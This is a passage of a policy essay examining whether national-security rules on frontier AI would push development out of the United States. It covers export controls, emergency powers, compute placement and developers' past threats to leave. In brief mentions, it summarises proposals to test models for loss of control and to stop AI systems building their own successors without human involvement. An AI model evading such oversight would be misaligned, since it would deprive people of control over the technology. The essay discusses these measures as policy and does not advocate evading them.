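# Would national security rules drive AI development out of the United States?

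## What could move abroad, and which rules might move it

A few companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI models. The best known of these "frontier developers" are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For years almost no laws dealt specifically with them, but governments have started to write some because the newest models have obvious uses for spies, soldiers and criminals. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The White House had opposed most AI regulation until then, but it briefly considered government review of models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws.

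A security rule is a legal duty or restriction that a government places on an AI developer for national security reasons. Such rules raise an old worry in economic policy, that an industry burdened at home will move elsewhere. If a government drove an AI developer out, it would also lose some control over the technology it wanted to secure.

### The parts of a frontier developer

"Leaving" sounds like one act, but a frontier developer is a bundle of things that move at very different speeds.

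An AI developer's main product is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Weights can cross a border over an ordinary network connection within a day or so, which also makes them attractive to thieves. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, is much harder to move because a large data centre needs land, a grid connection and cooling. Many developers rent compute from hyperscalers, the few companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft among them) that own very large cloud data centres. A developer that rents can train its next model in another country without owning a building there, provided somebody has already installed the chips.

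Staff move one household at a time, and they need visas. A company can also move gradually, by opening a second office abroad and letting it grow while the first one shrinks, so there is no single date of departure. Moving the legal seat, the country whose law charters the company, mostly involves paperwork, taxes and a shareholder vote. Customers stay where they are, and a developer that wants to sell to them has to obey the law where they live.

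Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so some of its ownership can pass between countries on any trading day without anything else about the company changing. But shareholders also bear the cost of a rule, and they can press managers to escape it. There is little evidence of how they react to slower development, and it doesn't show alarm. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's stock rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the company announced a delay to its next model and a short wait before using new models in research. One morning's price is weak evidence, and the stock had dipped below its offer price the week before.

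In some companies the parts already sit in different countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, under an American parent whose shares trade in New York, and it sells almost everywhere. So the question "will they leave?" contains at least five others:

- Where does the next training run happen? A training run is the long computation that produces a new model's weights. A developer can place one abroad while every employee stays put.
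- Where does the next data centre go up? The decision shapes the map for years, and the builder is often a hyperscaler rather than the developer.
- Where do the researchers work?
- Which country charters the parent company, and on which exchange do its shares trade?
- Do foreign rivals grow instead? In this case no American company need do anything at all.

One part of an AI developer's business could move abroad without the others, so evidence that rules would move one part tells us little about the rest. A developer could rent a data centre in the Gulf and remain American in every other respect, or reincorporate in Ireland without moving any chips.

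### Relocation, displacement and arbitrage

Relocation means moving existing training, staff, headquarters or legal seat to another country, for example by closing a San Francisco laboratory and reopening it in Toronto. Displacement means that growth happens abroad instead of at home, though no company moves. For example, a new rule might delay a San Francisco developer's next model by three months, and a company in Paris might win the customers and hire the people to serve them. Displacement is harder to see because nobody announces it, and measuring it requires an estimate of how much growth would have happened at home without the rule.

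Regulatory flight covers both, but only where a rule was the cause. A developer that builds in Norway because power is cheap there does not count. Telling these cases apart is much of what makes this subject difficult, because companies have a strong incentive to blame regulation for decisions they would have made anyway.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that it falls under the lighter of two sets of rules, with or without moving the work. For example, the European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California's S.B. 53, the state's main frontier AI law, starts at 10^26. CSIS reported that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one. A developer with a model between the thresholds could keep it off the European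 market and sell it in California under lighter rules, without relocating any staff.

Governments know that companies move work to countries with looser rules. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that countries competing for AI must trade the risk of this arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, and that the pressure may lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. Lancieri expects those efforts to face difficulties because countries' interests differ so much.

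### What the rules demand

Security rules impose different requirements, so they affect different parts of a developer's operations. Some of the laws below are labeled safety laws, but this section includes them because the harms they cover, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, are also national security concerns.

**Protecting weights from theft.** California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and update it at least once a year. The framework must describe, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Describing protections is far cheaper than being required to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Security measures of some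 kind appear in eight of the nine laws, bills and voluntary codes that the think tank CSIS compared. The exception, which surprised CSIS, was a framework that Anthropic had proposed.

**Vetting staff.** The closest American law to a vetting rule for AI staff is section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026. It became law on 18 December 2025, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The section requires the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists insider threats among the risks the framework must address. A standard on insider threats could well include background checks, but the section is not a general vetting rule for AI researchers. It also does not bind companies directly. The Pentagon must first develop the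 framework and then write it into its contracting rules, as the lawyer Ferraro explains in *CMMC for AI*. Even then, the framework would apply only to companies that sell to the Pentagon, and a developer could avoid it by turning down the contract.

Export controls are the main tool for limiting foreign access. They require a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign places or people. American law also counts some sharing within the United States as an export. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. The rule exempts American citizens and permanent residents but covers many researchers on temporary visas.

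Export controls can therefore give an American laboratory a reason to hire foreign scientists abroad, by making it harder to employ them in the United States. They can also hinder a move by requiring a company to get a licence before it takes its own technology out of the country. The government has already applied export controls to AI models, in a directive of 12 June 2026 that blocked non-citizens' access to two Anthropic models. Most proposals would apply further up the supply chain. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports as ways to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These would mainly affect companies that make and sell chips and chipmaking equipment.

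**Outside testing before release** is voluntary at the federal level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for early government access. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary too.

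Attempts to make outside evaluation compulsory have mostly failed. CSIS found that the requirement appeared in drafts of both S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act but not in the final version of either. Illinois kept the requirement in S.B. 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the annual independent audits begin only in 2028. An annual audit is also different from a test that a model must pass before anyone can use it. In Congress, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further by requiring developers to disclose information about their systems before deploying them, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a sympathetic review from a research institute that works on AI risk. The bill has not become law.

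A government power to delay or block AI models would be the heaviest kind of rule, but so far it has only been proposed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for independent evaluation of frontier models. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would also let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. It would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators were working on a similar power, along with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws.

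The record in the states gives some reason to doubt that such a power will pass. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS studied includes that requirement.

### Amodei's outline of November 2026

The fullest public sketch of a strict American regime is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for federal legislation. Amodei heads a company that would be subject to that regime.

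Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for national security risks, including biological risks, cybersecurity risks and loss of control. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would keep AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

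One of the details that matter most for location is in the testing provisions. They would let the government block commercial releases and also "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Quartz's account of the June plan had mentioned only deployments. A developer would face a ban on release in the American market wherever it had trained the model, but it might try to avoid a ban on training by doing that work in another country.

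The second detail is the waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a significantly more capable new model could not help to develop the next one, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the delay using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Lifland stresses that both figures are medians of wide distributions. If these estimates are right, this rule alone would give the lead only to a rival that was already within a few months of it.

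Amodei responds to the fear of Chinese gains by proposing to slow China as well. The outline pairs domestic regulation with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on remote Chinese use of data centres, and better protection for weights and research secrets. These measures address displacement towards China, but they do less about a developer in a friendly country, which could keep buying the chips. Lifland doubts that they are enough even for China. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so some agreement between the two governments is probably necessary.

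None of the outline is law. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and put off training its next model from November to January, but it can reverse both decisions. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

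### Where the disagreement lies

There are three main views on what such rules would do. The first is that costly rules will drive developers abroad, or let foreign competitors overtake those that stay. The second is that American developers cannot leave in any way that matters, because their chips, money, staff and legal obligations tie them to the United States. The third is that the danger comes from unpredictable government power. A company may accept an expensive rule that it can plan for, but still want to get away from officials who can cut off its product overnight.

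Much of this dispute is about facts. The camps disagree about how the cost of complying with a rule compares with the cost of moving, and whether a developer that moved would still face the rule when selling in the United States. They also disagree about how hard it would be to move compute and researchers out of the country, and whether a developer that moved its legal seat abroad would move its actual development work too.

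## The view that costly rules will drive developers abroad

On the first view, a security rule can defeat its own purpose. If it makes AI development at home slower or more expensive, developers can move their work to a country without such a rule, or developers already there can catch up. The government can no longer monitor or control work that has moved abroad, and the country is less safe than it would have been without the rule.

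Any of these four premises could be false even if the other three are true, and people who make the argument seldom defend all four. They also differ on whether the danger is relocation or displacement, which affects what would count as evidence.

### The premises and who asserts them

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) collects many such statements and argues against their reasoning. Some are about money spent on compliance instead of building models. Others are about delay, because models improve so quickly that one held up for months of official review might be obsolete by its release. In its response to a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) counted 781 AI bills introduced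 in state legislatures that year and said the patchwork risked "bogging down innovation".

American politicians who make this argument nearly always cite China as the country without such rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's order on AI safety had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules.

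China does regulate AI, however. Rules from 2023 require a security assessment before some AI services reach the public. Abiri reports that these rules delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months, which supports the claim that rules cause delay.

China is also a poor example because an American developer worried about security rules is unlikely to move there. Lax Chinese rules could cause displacement but are unlikely to cause relocation. Developers would relocate only to a friendly country with chips, power and a tolerable legal system. In 2025 the country with lax rules was arguably the United States itself. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggested that Trump's executive order scrapping Biden's safety measures might encourage companies to shift operations into the country. Strict federal rules would reduce that attraction before they drove any developers abroad.

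Within three weeks in early 2025, OpenAI made both versions of the argument, each to a different government. Its submission to the White House made the displacement argument. It said that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states", reasoning that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones and so burden only one side of the race. It did not say that OpenAI or anyone else would move. Abiri reads the passage as a warning that development will go to places with minimal oversight, which is a stronger claim than the one OpenAI made.

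OpenAI raised the possibility of moving work out of Britain when the government there consulted on copyright. One option would have let authors and publishers keep their works out of AI training. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) argued that developers choose where to train "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that expensive requirements would give them reason to train elsewhere. Researchers would then follow the training. OpenAI had chosen Britain for its first foreign office in 2023, partly to hire British researchers, and it warned that a worse legal climate would make it hard to expand research there. The consultation concerned copyright rather than security, but the proposed mechanism is the same, and this is the clearest account of it from a frontier developer.

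Some evidence suggests that a company can move its training out of a country without leaving itself. *Permission to learn*, a paper on the same copyright problem by the British think tank Onward, reports that the London company Stability AI says it does all its training outside Britain. Onward blames British copyright law, but cheaper power and more plentiful chips abroad could explain the choice just as well. Because copyright law is territorial, a developer also has a legal reason to stress that it did its copying elsewhere. Onward adds that nobody trains ChatGPT or Claude in Britain, but this is weak evidence because American companies make both and would probably have trained them in America regardless of British law.

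The large developers did not all ask the White House for the same things in their submissions, as Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. Google, like OpenAI, wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but it attributed this risk to a shortage of energy. It also asked the government to build up its own capacity to assess powerful AI systems. So a developer can believe that AI work might leave the country and still want the government to test its models.

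The last premise, that the loss would damage security, depends heavily on where the work goes. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. OpenAI likewise wrote that state laws might "undermine our national security". The harm is easy to see if a Chinese company takes the lead. But if an American developer moves a training run to Canada, the US government loses some legal control while the work stays in an allied country. The damage then depends on details such as whether the Canadian data centre protects the weights as well as the American one would have.

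### Supporters of regulation who share the worry

People who want strict rules have raised the same problem. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out one of the early detailed plans for regulating frontier models, including the possibility of requiring licences to develop them. The paper's 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They listed how to avoid "regulatory flight" as an open problem, and conceded that rules could backfire if they led companies to move to places with lighter ones. They suggested tying the rules to the models that people in a country can use, since customers rarely move abroad to use a different model.

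That remedy suits rules about release better than rules about training. Anderljung and colleagues also accepted that any compliance cost slows innovation, other things equal. They weighed this against the drawbacks of having no rules, including the uncertainty and the public backlash that might follow an accident. They tentatively concluded that rules limited to a few very capable models could support useful innovation.

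Cloud computing makes the problem harder, because a developer that rents its compute can avoid a rule without moving its offices. Suppose Congress required large American cloud providers to identify every customer training a frontier model and to cut off any that lacked approval. A customer could rent from a provider in a country without the requirement and still reach the machines over the internet. The American providers would lose business, and the government would lose information. Customers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to switch.

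The usual answer is for countries to adopt the same checks. Banking has a model for this in the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets common standards against money laundering. A tougher version would limit sales of the best chips to countries that join. That would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in chips, and it could reduce American chipmakers' sales.

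OpenAI asked for something similar in its White House submission. It proposed cybersecurity, weight protection and staff security controls for data centres in allied countries, ideally "globally synced and coordinated" among their governments. If all the allies had the same controls, a developer could not avoid them by moving from one to another. A rival country outside the group would still lack them, but it would be a much less attractive place for an American developer to work.

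### What developers threatened, and what they did

Warnings that "companies will leave" are common, but it is much rarer for a named frontier developer to say that it might leave. The best documented case concerned withdrawing from a market rather than moving a laboratory.

In May 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the current draft would be "overregulating". Perrigo (2023) reported his threat to leave under the headline *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. His fuller remarks in Malay Mail (2023) were milder than the headline: OpenAI would try to comply, and would cease operating in Europe only if it could not, because there were "technical limits to what's possible".

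Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained", though he offered companies a voluntary pact to cover the period before the law took effect. By Friday, two days after the episode began, Altman was writing that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

OpenAI got some of what it wanted from the EU, but the influence that can be traced came from ordinary lobbying. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports that the company successfully argued against placing its general-purpose systems in the "high risk" category, which carries strict legal duties. OpenAI says it commented on the draft in September 2022, eight months before Altman spoke. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) draws on documents showing that the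 company pressed for a weaker law while publicly calling for stronger guardrails.

The Act the EU adopted in 2024 still placed duties on general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed. By February 2025, OpenAI was discussing details of the transparency rules with the EU's AI Office, such as whether developers could give the size of their training data as a range. It told the British government that developers with a European presence would "likely comply" with whatever labelling standards that office chose.

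If OpenAI had carried out the threat, it would have stopped serving European customers but kept building models in San Francisco. Some companies have taken smaller steps of this kind. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed AI models in Europe or kept them out, citing legal uncertainty. Those decisions limited Europeans' access to products, but they are not evidence that the companies moved any research.

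California's S.B. 1047 drew a second round of warnings in 2024. In August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Kwon was predicting other people's departures from California, not from the United States, and he argued that the federal government should make such rules instead. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Amodei made the same point in an interview that summer and dismissed talk of moving headquarters as negotiating leverage.

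Wiener softened S.B. 1047 in August, before Kwon's letter arrived, partly to meet objections from Anthropic. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so no developer had to choose between complying and leaving. Almost six months later, OpenAI was still citing the bill to the White House as the kind of law Congress should shield American developers from. Newsom signed the lighter S.B. 53 in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

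The third case, from 2025, did not involve security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its commercial arm, which a charity controlled. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan. The company said it had no plans to leave. In October California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a revised plan and announced commitments from OpenAI that included staying in California. The state would have had little reason to seek that promise unless it thought OpenAI might leave. However, it presumably feared a move to another American state, and the company did not move.

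The most detailed proposal for strict rules in the 2026 federal debate came from a developer. In his outline, Amodei asked Congress to create a power to block training runs, without threatening to leave the United States.

None of the three cases shows a frontier developer moving its development work abroad because of a rule. But they are a poor test of whether rules would cause such a move. In Europe, OpenAI threatened to stop serving customers. In California, the warnings were about leaving the state rather than the country, and S.B. 1047 never took effect.

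### The reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The argument that costly rules will drive developers abroad rests on this belief, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it requires three assumptions: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules slow developers enough for their removal to make a real difference, and that reaching the frontier first adds more to security than hasty development takes away.

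Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence against a lasting American lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. He concludes that deregulation creates permanent risks in exchange for an advantage that lasts only months. The figures are nearly two years old, and they also support the opposing view. If rivals are only months apart, a rule that delays developers by a few months is more likely to change who leads. Abiri therefore has to argue that a lead of a few months is worth little, which is a judgement about security that can't be made from leaderboard scores.

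Abiri draws mostly on other industries to assess whether rules slow companies down. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, and participants raised about 15 per cent more funding. At the US Food and Drug Administration, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let the agency collect fees from drug companies. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

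These examples are good evidence for the value of competent regulators, but weaker evidence that rules need not slow AI. The sandbox helped companies through an existing approval process. A review of nearly ten months is far quicker than one of twenty-seven, but it would still be a very long wait for an AI model. Abiri also presents, as early data on AI regulation, a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth, but that survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

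More importantly, hardly any of this evidence tracks whether companies moved. Abiri's only figure about moving comes from a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for technology start-ups, in which 43 per cent of founders said they were actively considering taking their headquarters out of Britain. Considering a move does not commit a founder to making one, and Tech Nation's evidence pointed to shortages of capital and skilled staff. That fits the explanation Abiri takes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If Bradford is right, a rule would have to be very costly to outweigh America's advantages in those areas.

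Abiri's third argument challenges the flight view most directly. Without oversight, he writes, fast development spreads tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. When each country rushes to develop AI, all of them become less safe. By this reasoning, a rule that lowers those risks could be worth adopting even if it displaces some development. But Abiri is arguing against people who would give up oversight altogether. His argument does not address the concern of someone like Anderljung, who wants oversight and worries that a particular rule, adopted by one country alone, will move the dangerous work out of its reach.

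### Threats as bargaining

Critics of this view can point out that developers have threatened to leave and then stayed. But those threats may still have worked by softening the rules.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost a developer $500 million and moving abroad would cost it $300 million. A government that believes both numbers will trim the rule until complying costs less than $300 million, and the developer will stay. Anyone who counts departures will find none and may decide that the fear of flight was foolish, although that fear cut the rule's cost by more than two fifths. If moving would really cost $3 billion, the developer's threat to leave is a bluff, but officials cannot see its accounts and may trim the rule anyway, so an outside observer cannot tell this case from the first.

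Lancieri and colleagues describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government enforces its rule or tolerates the evasion, and companies can leave the market as their last move. In their account, companies also play countries off against one another, which can shape a rule before it is adopted, and the fear that companies will leave can weaken rules even if none do. They think that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in shaping EU rules this way, and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator so thoroughly that they blocked enforcement of European data protection law.

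A government that refused to give way would show whether a threat to leave was a bluff. The closest example is Breton's refusal in 2023. Altman withdrew his threat within two days without any public concession, which suggests that OpenAI valued the European market more than it feared the draft. The California cases are less clear. Newsom had several objections to S.B. 1047 and heard from many opponents of the bill, so nobody can say how much the talk of departures influenced him. In 2025 Bonta obtained a promise to stay, but he also let the restructuring go ahead.

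If bargaining does soften rules, the ones that become law are those that developers could accept, so their staying under S.B. 53 or the AI Act is weak evidence of how they would respond to much stricter rules. A power to stop a training run, or a waiting period that an agency could extend, could cost a frontier developer far more than publishing a safety framework does. No developer has yet had to decide whether to stay under a rule like that.

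## The view that American developers cannot leave

The US government might stop a developer from moving abroad even if the developer could afford to go. Anders Woodruff makes the fullest case for this in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay that the AI safety research group Redwood Research published in February 2026. Woodruff accepts that developers might badly want to leave, perhaps because of strict federal rules or because a president had turned government power against them. But Woodruff argues that the president could stop them under existing law and probably would.

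### Woodruff's argument

Woodruff imagines a developer that moves abroad to escape the American government's leverage. Opening a headquarters in Zurich would not achieve that if the company still rented data centres in Virginia from Amazon, because the government could give orders to Amazon. To become independent, the developer would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property (mostly model weights and research secrets).

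The president can block most of that. Export controls can stop the chips, and emergency economic powers can freeze the money and perhaps the weights. But Woodruff thinks these measures probably would not stop individual employees from leaving with their own savings. The company could not leave in secret, because it would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would also be breaking the law.

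A developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Woodruff expects it to fall behind its rivals unless it was already extremely far ahead. It would lose its American investors and bank accounts, and almost every large international bank would refuse its business for fear of losing access to the United States. Most of its compute is probably in America, though Woodruff found no good figures for individual companies. Its staff would have to rebuild their models from what they remembered.

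A president would also have to be willing to use these powers. Woodruff compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and expects public outcry and alarm among security officials. Woodruff also cites the White House's AI plan of July 2025, which called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and bipartisan support for limits on chip sales. This is good evidence that Washington wants to keep its lead, but less direct evidence of what a president would do to an American company that tried to leave, because no frontier developer has tried.

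Woodruff concludes that developers cannot bargain by threatening to relocate. That may be true of bargaining with the White House, but most of the threats in the American cases so far were to leave a state, and California cannot impose export controls on a company moving to Texas. The argument also applies only to relocation, because a power to keep American developers in the country would not prevent displacement.

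Preventing a company from leaving is also much easier than taking it over, so a government could keep a developer in the country long before it could nationalise it. Woodruff notes that a president cannot seize private property without the consent of Congress, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed such a seizure have expired.

### What export law can stop

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules on exporting commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. The rules apply to the movement of an item, whether or not anyone sells it, so a company that trucks its own chips from Texas to its own building in Toronto is exporting them.

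Many exports, however, need no licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. Sending advanced AI chips to a close ally has generally needed no licence since the government stopped enforcing a broader rule in 2025. The regulations are therefore not a standing ban on moving to Canada, but Woodruff claims the executive could quickly turn them into one without asking Congress.

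The Commerce Department's quickest way to impose export controls is to send a company a private letter. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the department can "inform" a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models took the same form and applied even to the company's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

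That letter bears on one of the weaker steps in Woodruff's argument. Woodruff writes that moving a developer's intellectual property abroad "would be illegal", but in February 2026 the government was enforcing no general export control on model weights, and Just Security reports that the two Anthropic models had not been subject to any before June. The department then showed that it could create such a control overnight. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). The department can restrict the export of weights, but it has to act before the file leaves, and copying the file abroad might take a day. Afterwards officials could still prosecute executives who had broken a rule, but they could not delete the foreign copy.

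The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some chips made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip using certain American software or equipment, the United States can require a licence to deliver that chip to certain buyers, even if the chip never enters the United States. The Commerce Department usually names those buyers on its Entity List, which covers organisations that face special export restrictions. When the department listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, the foundries that made their chips needed an American licence before sending them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

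The foreign direct product rule is probably the strongest tool against a developer that wanted to leave. AI chips age quickly, so after two or three years the developer's old chips in Texas would matter much less than its next order. It could leave them behind and have new ones delivered straight to Norway. The rule would let Washington interrupt that delivery because the leading chip factories all depend on American equipment. Woodruff adds that officials could threaten a chipmaker's own access to American tools if it kept supplying the company.

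A researcher can still legally resign and emigrate. An engineer could break export law just by explaining controlled technology to a foreign employer, but the law does not cover general skill. The government has gone further in one field. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China. The government could adopt a similar rule for AI research, but enforcing it against someone who joined a laboratory in Paris would be a much bigger step. Woodruff expects that the knowledge individuals took with them would not be enough to compete, but the essay gives little evidence for this.

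### What emergency powers can stop

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, passed in 1977, is better suited to stopping transfers of money. A president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat", wholly or largely from outside the United States, to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The president can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

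The condition about foreign interests would rarely protect a company moving abroad, because the company would have to deal with a foreign landlord, bank or company registry. The government has already used the act to restrict American investment in chips abroad. The condition about a foreign threat is harder for the government to meet, since an American company would be the one deciding to leave. Woodruff thinks the government could point to the danger of frontier AI escaping American control, and notes that officials and courts have read this condition broadly.

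The act also contains an exemption that Woodruff does not discuss. The president may not use the act to regulate, directly or indirectly, the export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, artworks and news feeds. A developer could argue that the exemption covers model weights because they are information in the ordinary sense. The government could answer that weights are closer to a machine than to a book, and that the exemption leaves out some items that export law controls. Either side could win, so the act might not stop a developer from moving weights abroad, though it is much better suited to freezing bank accounts.

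The act is even weaker at stopping people from leaving. It exempts transactions that ordinarily go with travel, including living expenses, so a president could hardly use it to stop a researcher from buying a plane ticket and renting a flat in London. But if a foreign company hired two hundred such researchers and tried to buy their old employer's assets, the president could block the purchase.

### Limits on placing compute abroad

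In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited a gradual departure. The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to many more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Large cloud companies could get a general authorisation instead of applying for each shipment, but an American company that did so had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than a quarter outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. The rule also placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

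The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that an older licence requirement still applies to advanced chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, wherever the buyer is located. A supplier therefore needs a licence to ship such chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, but the requirement does not limit how much compute an American company can put in Finland.

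The administration then loosened controls on China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip with case-by-case review. A government willing to let its main rival buy such chips might also let a developer move to Canada.

Woodruff sees important differences between chip sales and a developer's departure. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to American companies, while a departure would take those abroad. Officials can also defend chip sales as a way to make other countries depend on American technology, and can cut them off later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back. These are sensible reasons to expect a harder line on departures. The H200 rule gives them some support, because it allowed more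 sales abroad but still kept a minimum share for American customers. Exporters must show that the total computing power they send under the rule will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

### The data centre tax threat

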